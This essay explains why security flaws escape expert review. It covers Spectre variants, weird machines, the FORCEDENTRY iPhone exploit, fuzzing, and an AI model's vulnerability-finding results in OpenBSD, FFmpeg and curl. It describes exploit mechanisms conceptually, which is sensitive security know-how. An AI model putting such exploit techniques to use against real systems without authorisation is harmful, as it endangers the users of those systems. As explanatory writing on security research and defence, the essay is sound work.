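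Other assumptions were wrong about what an attacker might do. Chip makers had tried to separate predictions made for the kernel from those made for ordinary programs, so that a program could not influence the kernel's predictions. In 2025, *Training Solo*, from the VUSec group at VU Amsterdam, described ways to make the kernel mistrain its own predictor, and reported that these attacks work even if the separation is perfect. A month later, *Exploiting Inaccurate Branch History in Side-Channel Attacks* (2025) described another attack that crossed the boundary with every Spectre defence switched on.

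The VMScape attack exploited a boundary that existing defences did not fully protect. Cloud companies rent out virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical machine. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* reported that researchers at ETH Zurich could break the isolation between a rented machine and the host that runs it. They read memory, including encryption keys, at 32 bytes a second, according to the abstract quoted by Semiconductor Engineering (2025).

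In August 2026 another team published Interrupt Injection. An interrupt is a signal that makes a processor pause its current work to deal with something else. The Hacker News (2026) explained that the kernel clears the predictor before using it, but the attacker times an interrupt to arrive between the clearing and the use and contaminate the predictor again. Privacy Guides' *Spectre is Back* (2026) reported that the attack read kernel memory with almost 92 per cent accuracy on machines with all modern Spectre v2 defences enabled. Intel and AMD confirmed the behaviour.

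In 2018, Kocher and colleagues suggested exploiting the return from an interrupt and noted that the effect of interrupts on speculation was unknown, although Privacy Guides wrote that people had widely assumed interrupts to be harmless. The 2018 suggestion differed from the 2026 attack in its details, but it identified a place to look more than eight years in advance.

### Whether naming a category closes it

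These attacks have apparently done little damage. According to Dark Reading, neither Gruss nor Intel knew of any real break-in that had used them as of July 2024. Fogh predicted in 2018 that Spectre would become like tuberculosis after penicillin, still unpleasant but much less dangerous. In January 2018 Schneier predicted worse flaws that would let attackers alter or delete data on other people's machines, but the later attacks described here only read data.

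The absence of known break-ins is encouraging but not conclusive. A processor discards the evidence of its wrong guesses, so a victim might never notice the theft. Criminals also have easier options than timing a cache, such as tricking someone into revealing a password. Schneider told the workshop that many other vulnerabilities were easier to exploit.

Some attacks have also been slow. At 32 bytes a second, VMScape would need about a year to read a gigabyte, compared with a little over a day at the speed of the 2018 demonstration. But an attacker who knows where a key is stored can read it in a second or two, even at the slower rate. Not all attacks have been slow, either. One published in September 2026 recovered a protected form of the administrator's password within minutes.

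Naming the category made the search for flaws much more productive. Researchers could classify possible attacks, share tools and check new chips for known leaks. In April 2026 a team published a program that automatically searches processors for such leaks, and it found one in several generations of AMD chips. The long list of new variants is therefore partly a result of this searching, and doesn't show that processors have become less secure.

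But naming the attack does not identify all its variants, and removing the cause would mean making chips without speculation and caching, which Kocher estimated would be noticeably slower. He also thought manufacturers might keep making vulnerable designs for up to 30 years, even if better ones were available immediately.

Researchers have also searched some parts of the category more thoroughly than others. De Oliveira and Dutra point out in *µVM A microarchitectural Intermediate Language for Speculative Execution Testing* that most work on Spectre v2 has focused on Linux running on x86, the processor family made by Intel and AMD. Some people assumed that chips based on RISC-V, a newer and simpler instruction set, would resist such attacks. In August 2026 researchers in Germany and Belgium showed that three fast RISC-V processors were vulnerable to several kinds of Spectre, including the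 original bounds-check attack. RISC-V still had no dedicated instruction for stopping speculation, a defence that Intel's engineers had discussed with Kocher and his colleagues before the first paper came out.

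## Weird machines: exploits as programs for an unintended computer

One form of Spectre makes a victim's processor run fragments of code that the victim has already loaded. By 2018, attackers on software had been borrowing code in this way for two decades, and some researchers had come to see an exploit as a program. In *Exploit Programming*, Bratus, Locasto and colleagues (2011) argued that the attacker writes this program as crafted input, and the target's own code carries it out on a "weird machine", a computer inside the target that nobody designed. Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces the term to a 2009 talk.

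If an exploit is a program for an unintended computer, a list of what a product is supposed to do may leave out most of what an attacker can make it do.

### From overflows to borrowed code

Suppose a program sets aside 64 characters of memory for a visitor's name and copies in whatever the visitor types, without checking its length. Near that space, the program keeps the address of the instruction it should return to afterwards. A name that is too long overwrites the address, so the visitor can choose where the program goes next. This is a buffer overflow. In the classic version, the input also contained the attacker's own instructions, and the new address pointed to them.

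Bratus and colleagues noticed that even then, much of the attack was carried out by the target's own code. Its copying routine overwrote the address, and its return instruction made the jump. In 1997 a researcher known as Solar Designer showed that attackers didn't need to supply any code, because a standard library in the target's memory already contained a routine for starting other programs. In 2000 Tim Newsham chained several library calls together. Less than six months later, Gerardo Richarte described how to build almost any program from pieces of existing code.

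Meanwhile, defenders were working to stop the older attack. In 1995, Windows NT would run anything in memory that it could read, including data, according to *The Good, the Bad, and the Weird*, a 2018 blog post by the security firm Trail of Bits. Microsoft later changed this in an update to Windows XP, so that the processor would not run instructions hidden in data such as a visitor's name.

Shacham, Buchanan and colleagues (2008), in *Return-Oriented Programming*, pointed out that such defences assume a system is safe if attackers can't bring in malicious code. Return-oriented programming can perform any computation by linking short snippets of the target's own code, each ending in a return instruction, so defences that only keep out foreign code don't stop it.

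This route was already known, since Solar Designer and Richarte had published their results before Windows XP existed. According to Bratus and colleagues, many people had seen Solar Designer's result as only a trick for getting past one defence, and missed the broader point that attackers could reuse anything in a program's memory. The defence was still worth having because it made attacks harder, but it blocked only one method of attack and left the underlying flaw in place.

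### Intended states and weird states

Thomas Dullien (2017), in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, gave the idea a formal definition. He starts by describing the software the designer meant to build as a finite-state machine, which is possible because real computers have finite memory. A finite-state machine has a set of states and a rule that gives the next state and the output for each input. Designers seldom write this intended machine down in full. Programmers write code that makes a general-purpose computer emulate it.

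The computer has many more possible states than the intended machine. Dullien sorts them into three groups:

- A sane state represents a state of the intended machine.
- A transitory state is a step between two sane states, and it leads to the intended one whatever the attacker does.
- A weird state is any other state. Most come from programming errors, but faulty hardware can also cause them.

A hypothetical drinks machine charges three coins. It has three intended states: no coins paid, one coin paid and two coins paid. A third coin releases a drink and resets the machine to the first state. The refund button returns one coin if the customer has any left to reclaim. The machine's security property, a rule that the intended machine always obeys, is that customers never get out more than they put in.

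The programmer stores the number of coins in three bits of memory, which can hold any number from 0 to 7. The refund routine checks that the number isn't zero, returns a coin and subtracts one. The numbers from 3 to 7 are weird states, because they don't correspond to anything in the design. Suppose a customer can flip one of the bits.

| Event | Stored number | State in the design | Coins returned so far |
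|---|---|---|---|
| Customer inserts two coins | 2 | Two coins paid | 0 |
| One bit flips | 6 | None | 0 |
| Customer presses refund three times | 3 | None | 3 |
| Customer presses refund again | 2 | Two coins paid | 4 |
| Customer presses refund twice more | 0 | No coins paid | 6 |

The customer has paid two coins and received six. On every press, the refund routine did exactly what the programmer wrote, but it was working on a number the programmer had never expected.

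Dullien's weird machine arises when a program's ordinary routines operate on weird states. The routines become the machine's instructions, and the attacker's inputs determine the order in which they run. Because nobody designed these instructions, the attacker has to work out what they do. Dullien defines exploitation as choosing a suitable sane state, moving from it into a weird one, and then sending inputs that break a security property. In the example, the exploit is the six presses of the refund button.

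This weird machine can do little except count down, but that is enough to cost the owner four coins. Researchers have often tried to show how powerful a weird machine is by proving that it can perform any computation. Dullien thought his definition matched real attacks better, because an attacker only needs to break the rule.

Paykin, Mertens and colleagues (2019), in *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation*, objected that the definition misses some attacks. Suppose the bit flip changes the stored number from 0 to 2. Both are sane states, so no weird state is involved, yet the customer can collect two coins without paying. They also thought the definition counted some harmless programs as exploits. They proposed comparing behaviour instead. A compiler translates a programmer's code into a lower-level language, and on their account an exploit makes the translated program do something the original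 never could.

Their definition handles the drinks machine better, but it needs a precisely defined original to compare with. For most software, the best available original is the program's source code, which may contain the designer's mistakes. Both definitions depend on someone knowing what the system was supposed to do.

### FORCEDENTRY

A much more elaborate weird machine turned up in 2021 on a Saudi activist's iPhone. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that the Israeli company NSO Group had installed its Pegasus spyware using an attack that Citizen Lab named FORCEDENTRY. The attackers needed only the victim's phone number or Apple username, and the victim didn't have to click anything. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's Project Zero, analysed a sample and called it one of the most technically sophisticated exploits they had ever seen.

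The attack began with a minor feature of Apple's messaging app that made GIFs (short animated images) loop endlessly. To do this, the phone copied any attached file whose name ended in ".gif" before showing the message. The copying software inferred the format from the file's contents rather than its name, which exposed the code for more than 20 formats, probably hundreds of thousands of lines. NSO's ".gif" was a PDF that used JBIG2, a format from the late 1990s for compressing black-and-white scans.

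JBIG2 stores the shape of a letter once and copies it wherever a similar letter appears on the page. The copies are slightly wrong, so the format can correct them by combining a patch with the pixels already on the page. It does this with logical operations, treating each pixel as a 1 or a 0. AND gives 1 only if both pixels are 1, and XOR gives 1 only if they differ.

These operations are useful for tidying up a letter "e", and engineers also build processors from them. Applying AND to two pixels and then XOR with 1 gives NAND, whose result is 0 only when both inputs are 1. Enough NANDs can form a circuit for anything a computer can calculate.

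Drawing commands normally affect only the page, but a counting error in Apple's decoder, the software that turns the file back into an image, let NSO's commands reach other parts of the phone's memory. In Dullien's terms, the error put the decoder into a weird state, and the drawing commands became instructions. NSO used more than 70,000 of them to define a small computer, with registers to hold numbers and circuits to add and compare them.

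The attackers needed this computer because they had to search the phone's memory and do arithmetic during the attack. In a web browser, an attacker can do this with a script, but JBIG2 has no scripting, and the decoder goes through the file only once. Beer and Groß called the result "pretty incredible, and at the same time, pretty terrifying".

A reviewer of the decoder would probably have started by checking that each of its 19 types of command drew what the standard required. The reviewer would not have checked whether the decoder could add two large numbers, because no single command does that. It can add them only when someone puts thousands of commands in the right order after an error has removed the edges of the page. Anyone reviewing the messaging feature would have had even less reason to think of addition, since that feature was supposed to make GIFs loop.

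However, fixing the counting error would have blocked this attack, and nobody had to imagine a computer made from drawing commands to find it. Beer and Groß describe the error as a "classic integer overflow", in which a total grows too large for the space allotted to it and starts again from a small number, like the mileage counter of an old car. The decoder's source code was freely available, so people outside Apple could have looked for the error too.

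An earlier Project Zero post had also described how Apple's software guessed image formats. As with the hijacked airliners, people already knew about several parts of the attack. The virtual computer was "unconceived", as far as the published evidence shows, but the overflow that made it possible was not.

Citizen Lab found the attack by examining victims' phones, not by testing the software. According to the lab's account, quoted in Daring Fireball's *NSO Group iMessage Zero-Click Exploit Captured in the Wild, Patched by Apple* (2021), it examined the activist's phone in March 2021 but found the suspicious files only later, when it went back to a backup of the phone. It recognised the files partly because they matched crashes on another hacked phone. The lab believed NSO had been using the exploit since at least February. Apple fixed the error on 13 September, about seven months later.

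Apple also told Project Zero that it had removed this way of handling GIFs from its next major release and restricted the available formats in the older one. These changes should also protect users against flaws in the other formats, including undiscovered ones.

In September 2023 Apple patched two more flaws that NSO had been exploiting. Beer (2025), in *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit*, found that the attackers had again given image files misleading names, this time inside a pass for Apple's Wallet app. Because this resembled the earlier attack, he first guessed that they had built another weird machine from image operations, but he was "completely wrong". Knowing the earlier attack in detail helped him recognise the disguise but misled him about what the file did.

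### A design that resists one kind of attacker

In the drinks machine example, the programmer could store the number of coins twice and have the machine shut down whenever the copies differ. If a customer can flip only one bit, and only between presses, the copies will always differ after a flip and the machine will pay out nothing more, so that customer cannot exploit it. Someone who can flip the same bit in both copies can still take four coins.

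Dullien proved a similar result for a more useful program. The program stores up to 5,000 secrets, each with its own password, and returns a secret to anyone who sends the right password. Passwords are 32-bit numbers, so there are about 4.3 billion possible passwords. The program is secure if an attacker can't get someone else's secret more often than by guessing. Dullien's attacker can pause the program at any moment and flip any one bit in memory, except in the seven cells that serve as the processor's registers.

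He wrote two versions of the program. The first keeps passwords and secrets in one long table and searches it from the top. The second is faster because it uses linked lists, in which each record also holds the address of the next one.

The attacker can defeat the second version by flipping one bit in an address, so that it points one cell too far along. The program then treats one of the attacker's own stored secrets as a password, and an address as the matching secret. The attacker knows this false password and uses it to withdraw the false record. While cleaning up afterwards, the program overwrites the victim's real password with an address. The attacker can work out that address, so he sends it as the password and receives the victim's secret.

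The table version contains no addresses to corrupt. Dullien worked through everything a bit flip could do to it and found five possibilities, such as changing one bit of a stored password or making two records share the same password. He showed that an attacker who couldn't flip bits could get the same results, or better, with at most 10,000 extra requests. The flip therefore helps an attacker no more than 10,000 extra guesses would, and that many guesses have about one chance in 430,000 of getting the secret.

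The proof is much stronger than a clean test result. A test covers only the attacks someone tried, while the proof covers every sequence of inputs an attacker with those powers could send, including ones nobody has thought of. The defender has to describe correctly what the attacker can do, but doesn't have to imagine the exploit.

Dullien chose the rule about registers for convenience and acknowledged that more powerful attackers exist. The attacker can flip only one bit and can't alter the program itself. The proof also assumes that the table version is secure when nobody corrupts its memory, and Dullien left readers to check the list of five possibilities against the code. His model of a computer has no clock or cache, so a leak like Spectre's could not appear in it.

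Size is the other obstacle. A reader can check the 45-line table version by hand, but the image software behind FORCEDENTRY was probably thousands of times longer.

### What testers can list

A tester of the original drinks machine could try inserting a coin and pressing refund in each of the three intended states. All six results would be correct, and the tests would cover the whole design. The five weird states add ten more combinations of state and action, but a tester working from the design would have no reason to try them.

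The tester could still cover them all by trying every stored number from 0 to 7, regardless of the design. But each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states, so this method soon becomes hopeless. A single kilobyte has 2^8192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits.

An expert's opinion that a flaw is harmless is weaker evidence than it sounds. Dullien gives three cases in which much of the field was convinced that attackers could not use a particular memory error, and was then proved wrong. One involved random bit flips in faulty memory chips. A weird machine's instructions are unfamiliar to everyone, so it is hard to say what an attacker could not do with them.

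Such an opinion can also become outdated. Bratus and colleagues recall an old hoax warning that just reading a certain email could ruin a computer. Experts laughed because messages were then plain text and could not do this. A few years later, email programs began to run code in messages, and the experts' advice was no longer correct.

*Technical Perspective*, an article in a computing journal, describes exploitability as a property of the whole system rather than one programmer's mistake. It claims that no modern system "ends up being only and exactly what it was meant to be". On this view, blocking one way into a weird machine leaves many others open.

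The history of return-oriented programming and NSO's two attacks support this, but the evidence has limits. Researchers publish the weird machines they find and seldom report searches that found nothing. The proofs behind many of these discoveries are also fairly informal. *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (2026) acknowledges that its proofs are sketches, which it calls standard practice in the field. These sketches identify the necessary building blocks and give reasons to think someone could combine them. FORCEDENTRY is firmer evidence because someone built the machine and used it.

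Defenders can guard against weird machines without listing everything those machines might do. Dullien recommends defences that detect large classes of weird states and immediately stop the program. Defences that block only one method of attack mostly create one-time work for the attacker, who can find a new method and reuse it. Trail of Bits similarly advises programmers to make each piece of code reject any input it wasn't meant to handle.

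Suppose the drinks machine has only one copy of the number, but shuts down if that number is greater than 2. There are nine ways to flip one bit from an intended state, and the check catches the five that lead to weird states. Two of the other four favour the customer, who can now gain at most two coins instead of four. The programmer can add this check without a theory about refunds. But the remaining attacks move the machine between sane states, as Paykin and colleagues warned, and only something like the second copy will catch them.

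A check can also introduce an unintended behaviour. Paykin and colleagues discuss a routine that prints a number, which the designer assumes will be zero or more. After the routine is translated into a lower-level language, an attacker can make it print negative numbers. If the programmer makes it skip negative numbers, it can print nothing, which the original routine never did. Making it print 0 instead removes that behaviour too.

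These measures have drawbacks. Searching a table of 5,000 entries takes longer than following a short list, and users may still want a format that Apple removes. It is also hard to tell how much of a weird machine they leave. Trail of Bits hoped to find weird machines automatically, but asked how a tool could recognise code that accepts too much when nobody has written down what the code should accept. It said that no such tool existed as of 2018.

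## Fuzzers and AI bug-finders: flaws that expert review missed

Weird machines are hard to find automatically, but many of the errors that create them make a program crash, which makes those errors easier to find. Since the late 1980s researchers have searched for them with fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of generated inputs to software and check for crashes. In 2026 AI models found old flaws in code that experts had read and fuzzers had tested for years. Those discoveries give some idea of how reliable the earlier clean results were.

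### From line noise to OSS-Fuzz

One stormy night in 1988, Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was logged in to a computer over a telephone line. Noise on the line put stray characters into his commands, and they crashed ordinary programs surprisingly often. He had students write a program that produced random characters and feed them to standard Unix tools. In 1990, Miller, Lars Fredriksen and Bryan So reported that they had tested almost 90 tools on seven versions of Unix, and had crashed between a quarter and a third of the tools they tried on each version.

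A program that expects a particular format rejects nearly all random input within the first few bytes. Coverage-guided fuzzers such as AFL, which Michał Zalewski released in 2013, alter inputs and record which parts of the program each one runs. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further. Zalewski once gave AFL a program for reading JPEG images and a text file containing the word "hello". AFL had no description of the format, but it eventually produced valid JPEGs.

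In December 2016 Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service that fuzzes open-source projects. By the following May it was processing 10 trillion test inputs a day and had found 17 vulnerabilities in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017). By May 2025 it had found over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects, according to its project page, Google's *OSS-Fuzz*. The service now covers more than 1,300 projects, but GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* warns that some still contain serious vulnerabilities after years of enrolment.

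### Running a line and testing its states

Suppose a restaurant's program splits the bill among the adults at a table. One line divides the total by the number of guests minus the number of children. If every guest is a child, the program divides by zero and crashes. A test with four guests and one child misses this bug. It still runs the line, so a report on code coverage, the share of lines that tests have run, counts the line as covered.

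If a fuzzer picks both 32-bit numbers at random, they will match about once in 4.3 billion tries. After running the line five million times, the fuzzer has a 99.88 per cent chance of having missed the fault, and it would need about three billion tries for an even chance of finding it. A person reading the line might see the problem in seconds.

Real fuzzers would do better on this example because they try zeros and repeated values early. They do worse when a fault appears only after many steps that all run the same code, because nothing then indicates that the fuzzer is getting closer.

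### How Mythos Preview searched

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it withheld from the public because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a simple method. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check.

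Each run started from a different file, so that hundreds of runs would not all find the same flaw. The model first rated how likely each file was to contain interesting flaws, and the researchers began with the highest-rated files. A final run filtered out trivial reports.

Carlini and colleagues also tried the model on about 1,000 projects from OSS-Fuzz, running it once at each of roughly 7,000 entry points. It caused 595 crashes at the two lowest of five severity levels and took full control of ten fully patched programs. Two earlier Claude models had each caused about 250 to 275 crashes at those two levels, and neither took full control of any program.

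### A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD

OpenBSD is an operating system with a strong reputation for security. The flaw was in how it handled TCP, a protocol that numbers the bytes a computer sends so that the receiver can report which ones have arrived. Since 1998 OpenBSD has accepted reports that cover separate ranges of bytes. If bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20 have arrived, the sender keeps a list of holes with one entry, bytes 11 to 14. A later report can shrink or delete a hole, or add a new one at the end of the list.

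1. OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported range was plausible, but did not check the start. This was usually harmless.
2. If a single report deleted the only hole and also added a new one, the code tried to attach the new hole to a record that no longer existed, and the machine crashed.
3. That should have been impossible, because the start of the range would have to be at or below the start of the hole and also above every byte acknowledged so far.
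4. TCP's numbers have 32 bits and wrap around to zero, so OpenBSD compared two of them by subtracting and looking at the sign. This works if they are within about 2.1 billion of each other, as real ones always are. An attacker could put the unchecked start about 2.1 billion away, where it passed both comparisons.

A 12-hour clock has the same problem if you judge "earlier" and "later" by the shorter way around. If the hole starts at 1 o'clock and the highest acknowledged byte is at 2, then 7 o'clock counts as later than 2 because it is five hours ahead. But 7 is six hours from 1 in either direction, so if the rule treats ties as earlier, 7 is both before 1 and after 2.

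Anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine could therefore crash it repeatedly. Reviewers had presumably assumed that one number could not be both too low and too high, but it can be when numbers wrap around to zero after reaching a maximum.

The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but, as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. If each run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the flaw, a team that stopped after 50 runs would have missed it 95 per cent of the time.

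### A line that tools had run five million times

The flaw in FFmpeg was in its code for H.264, a common video format that divides each frame into slices. When FFmpeg smooths the edge of a block of pixels, it sometimes uses the neighboring block, but only if both belong to the same slice. To check this, it keeps a table of which slice each position belongs to.

The table's entries are 16-bit numbers, from 0 to 65,535, and the programmers used 65,535 to mean "no slice". But the slice counter had no upper limit. If an attacker made a frame with 65,536 slices, the last one got the number 65,535. FFmpeg then treated a position outside the picture as part of that slice, and wrote to memory it should not have touched.

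The marker dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned the mistake into a vulnerability. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). If slice numbers in those runs had been random, the tools would have reached 65,535 about 76 times. But a fuzzer can't pick that number directly, because it first has to build 65,535 other slices in the same frame. Even if each slice had a 99 per cent chance of being followed by another valid one, the chance of reaching that number would be about 1 in 10^286.

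Coverage guidance would not have helped much, because the thousandth slice runs the same code as the hundredth. AFL roughly counts how many times each step runs, but it groups all counts of 128 or more together.

Ordinary video uses only a few slices per frame, so the programmers' assumption about slice numbers held for every file they were likely to see. People who relied on the fuzzing also assumed that if a line had run millions of times on varied input, any faults in it would have shown up. In Dullien's terms, the fuzzers had run the code without reaching the weird state.

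Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found other vulnerabilities too. This one was not critical, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

### Flaws that nobody checked

Some of the bugs were much less subtle. A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, let anyone on the internet take complete control of certain file servers. The code copied up to 400 bytes from a network message into a space that could hold only 96. Carlini and colleagues suggest that people skip such code because they think "obviously someone would have checked that before". Gruss had given Fogh much the same reason for doubting that chips could leak kernel memory.

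A reader who noticed the overflow might still have dismissed it. Compilers often add a guard value that stops this kind of attack, but the setting FreeBSD used protected only some routines that stored text. This routine stored its data as numbers, so it had no guard. The researchers understood this only after the model wrote a working exploit.

Fuzzers are also poor at finding flaws that don't cause a crash. Mythos Preview found one in wolfSSL, an encryption library, that let an attacker forge the certificates browsers use to recognise a bank's website. The forged site would have looked legitimate, and the program would have run normally, with no crash for a fuzzer to detect. The model could find such flaws by comparing what the code was supposed to do with what it did. But no automatic test can confirm these flaws as reliably as a crash confirms a memory error, so people have to judge more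 of the reports.

### Evidence from other searchers

Google had found similar gaps earlier, when its researchers used a language model to write more harnesses, the small programs that pass a fuzzer's inputs to the code under test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities* reports that in 2024 these harnesses exposed 26 vulnerabilities, including one about two decades old in OpenSSL, the encryption library behind most secure websites. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* lists another OpenSSL flaw, of low severity, that went unnoticed for 25 years until someone repaired a broken harness. The fuzzers could have found these flaws earlier, but they lacked harnesses that properly tested the affected code.

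Big Sleep, a project of Google's Project Zero and DeepMind, used an AI model to read code. In the autumn of 2024, the model found a memory error in SQLite, a widely used database, before the faulty version was released. Like the FFmpeg flaw, the error depended on a marker value, in this case -1 in a field that normally held a column's position. Existing fuzzing harnesses did not exercise the affected feature in its current form. The researchers then fuzzed it for 150 processor-hours and still did not find the error.

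### How many findings were real

Anthropic sells AI models, and it chose which findings to publish. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security), Bruce Schneier and David Lie called the April examples a "highlight reel" and objected that the company had not given a false-alarm rate. Anthropic had reported that contractors who reviewed 198 findings agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of cases, but this shows little about how often the model reported flaws that weren't there. Schneier and Lie added that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of the examples with smaller public models, although a flaw is easier to find once someone has described it.

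The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) added results from six outside security firms, which reviewed nearly all of the findings in that sample. Anthropic (2026) put later figures on a public dashboard. The curl results in the table come from curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg.

| Who checked | Findings checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly outside firms, to May 2026 | 1,752 that the model rated high or critical | 1,587 valid, of which 1,094 were high or critical |
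| Outside firms, to 2 November 2026 | 6,376 | 6,009 valid |
| curl's maintainers, May 2026 | 5 | 1 vulnerability, 1 ordinary bug, 3 false alarms |
| curl's maintainers, November 2026 | 45 | 5 vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, 4 errors |

The November rate of 94.2 per cent is high, but the firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the 37,966 candidates, and Anthropic sends them the most serious ones first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the valid findings include duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. VulnCheck, a security company, noted that Aisle fixed one OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it.

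The record is weaker on severity. The early agreement of 89 per cent did not hold in the larger sample, where reviewers confirmed only 62.4 per cent of the findings as high or critical. About five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers had given those ratings to 51.3 per cent.

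Garrity also questioned what share of the findings were valid, because Anthropic's ledger then listed more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones. This count is weaker evidence, since Anthropic can also mark the old version of an entry as withdrawn when its details change.

### What curl's maintainers found

curl is a tool and library for transferring data, with an estimated thirty billion installations. Someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned its code in May 2026 and sent the project a report with five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After hours of work, the maintainers agreed with one, of low severity. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, concluded that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing". Other AI tools had already led to two or three hundred fixes in curl, and he saw no sign that this one was much better, though he allowed that the earlier tools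 had had easier bugs to find.

In November, Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 more claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that five were real, all of low severity. One report got the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

The results from curl and from the outside firms may differ partly because they measure different things. Of the 45 reports in November, 41 (91 per cent) described a real bug of some kind, which is close to the firms' rate. Only 11 per cent described what curl's maintainers would call a vulnerability, and the maintainers had recently raised their standard. Many of the bugs appeared only with combinations of options that nobody is likely to use.

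Schneier was harsher in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, June 2026). He welcomed the finds but denied that Mythos was better than other models at this work, thought something about the data was "fishy", and complained that almost nothing had been patched. Anthropic has since published much more detail, which answers part of the complaint. Stenberg supports his doubt that the model is superior, but Mozilla's experience suggests otherwise. Its developers fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as they had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

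Which model is best matters little for judging the older tests. Earlier searchers missed the OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws, which were real and which the projects' maintainers fixed.

### What the old clean results were worth

Five million runs without a crash were good evidence that ordinary video would not break the FFmpeg line, but almost no evidence about what a frame with 65,536 slices would do. Thirty years of expert attention made OpenBSD safer for its users, but did not establish that the TCP code was free of simple arithmetic errors.

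Fuzzers have already removed thousands of the flaws they can find, so the ones that remain are mostly flaws that fuzzers are bad at finding. Because of this selection effect, a new method of finding flaws will look impressive compared with fuzzing, even if fuzzing has worked very well.

curl gives a fairer test because the new searchers went over code that people had fuzzed and audited heavily. In May the Mythos report found no memory errors at all in curl, and no problems in its most heavily tested parts. That supports the earlier clean results. But by November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, of which Stenberg attributed only 14 to mistakes that a language with built-in memory protection would probably have prevented. Most of the others were probably flaws of logic that would not have crashed the program. Fuzzing had been strong evidence about memory errors and weak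 evidence about everything else.

The AI's nearly clean result in May was also less reassuring than it seemed. In late May Stenberg expected about thirty published vulnerabilities by midyear, so roughly fifty of the 81 came later. Some of those may have been in newly written code, but most probably were not.

These cases show that people failed to search thoroughly for kinds of flaws they already knew about, but they are weaker evidence of a failure of imagination. Nobody had conceived of the particular flaw in OpenBSD, but every expert knew that numbers can wrap around and that programmers forget to check them. Stenberg had seen AI tools report new instances of familiar kinds of vulnerability, but not a new kind. These cases don't yet show that AI can find new kinds, though one maintainer's experience can't settle the question.

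### Whether defenders gain

Tools that find overlooked flaws can help defenders as well as attackers. Carlini and colleagues recall that fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but that defenders now depend on them. Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by offering Mythos Preview first to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. Schneier and Lie pointed out that this left out much of the software in hospitals, power grids and regional banks. The model was probably less capable with that software on its own, but an attacker who knew the field could make up for that.

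Finding flaws is now much faster than fixing them. By 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects, and knew of patches for 629. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. A flaw in a maintainer's queue is no longer unconceived, but it may go unheeded for lack of time. curl's maintainers were so overloaded that on 26 October they began handling less serious vulnerabilities in public, hoping that more people would help. Stenberg accepted that this would give attackers slightly longer to exploit the flaws.

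Defences that work against unknown flaws reduce the need to win this race. In the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview found several memory errors that an attacker could trigger over a network, but other protections kept it from turning any of them into a working remote attack, even after several thousand scans. It had more success when it started from an ordinary user's account on the machine, gaining complete control in nearly a dozen cases by combining two, three or four flaws.

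## Vulnerability rediscovery: what overlap between searchers says about coverage

Nobody can directly count the flaws that Anthropic's Mythos Preview missed in OpenBSD. One indirect way to estimate the number is to compare two searches of the same software. If the second search mostly finds flaws that the first had already found, few may remain, but if most are new, the first search missed many.

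The comparison rests on assumptions that real searchers seldom meet, and the resulting errors usually make the software look safer than it is.

### Counting fish and counting flaws

Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a pond. They catch 100 fish, mark them and put them back. Later they catch 80, and 8 of those carry a mark. Since a tenth of the second catch is marked, the 100 marked fish are probably about a tenth of all the fish in the pond, which makes the total about 1,000.

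The same sum works for software. If two people search a program independently and find 100 and 80 flaws, with 8 in common, the estimated total is

100 × 80 / 8 = 1,000.

Between them they have found 172 different flaws, so about 828 remain. The second person found 8 of the first person's 100, a rediscovery rate of 8 per cent. If all flaws are equally easy to find, that rate is also an estimate of the second search's coverage, the share of all flaws it found (80 out of 1,000).

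Chance also affects an overlap as small as eight flaws. Even if the program had 2,000 flaws, the two searches would share eight or more about one time in twenty.

The larger problem is that some flaws are much easier to find than others. Imagine a program with 100 easy flaws, each of which a searcher has a 50 per cent chance of finding, and 900 hard ones, each with a 1 per cent chance. Two searchers can each expect to find 50 easy flaws and 9 hard ones, or 59 in total. About 25 of these will be found by both, nearly all of them easy. The estimated total is then 59 × 59 / 25, or about 139, when the program actually has 1,000. Together the searchers have found 93 different flaws and think that about 46 remain, when 907 do.

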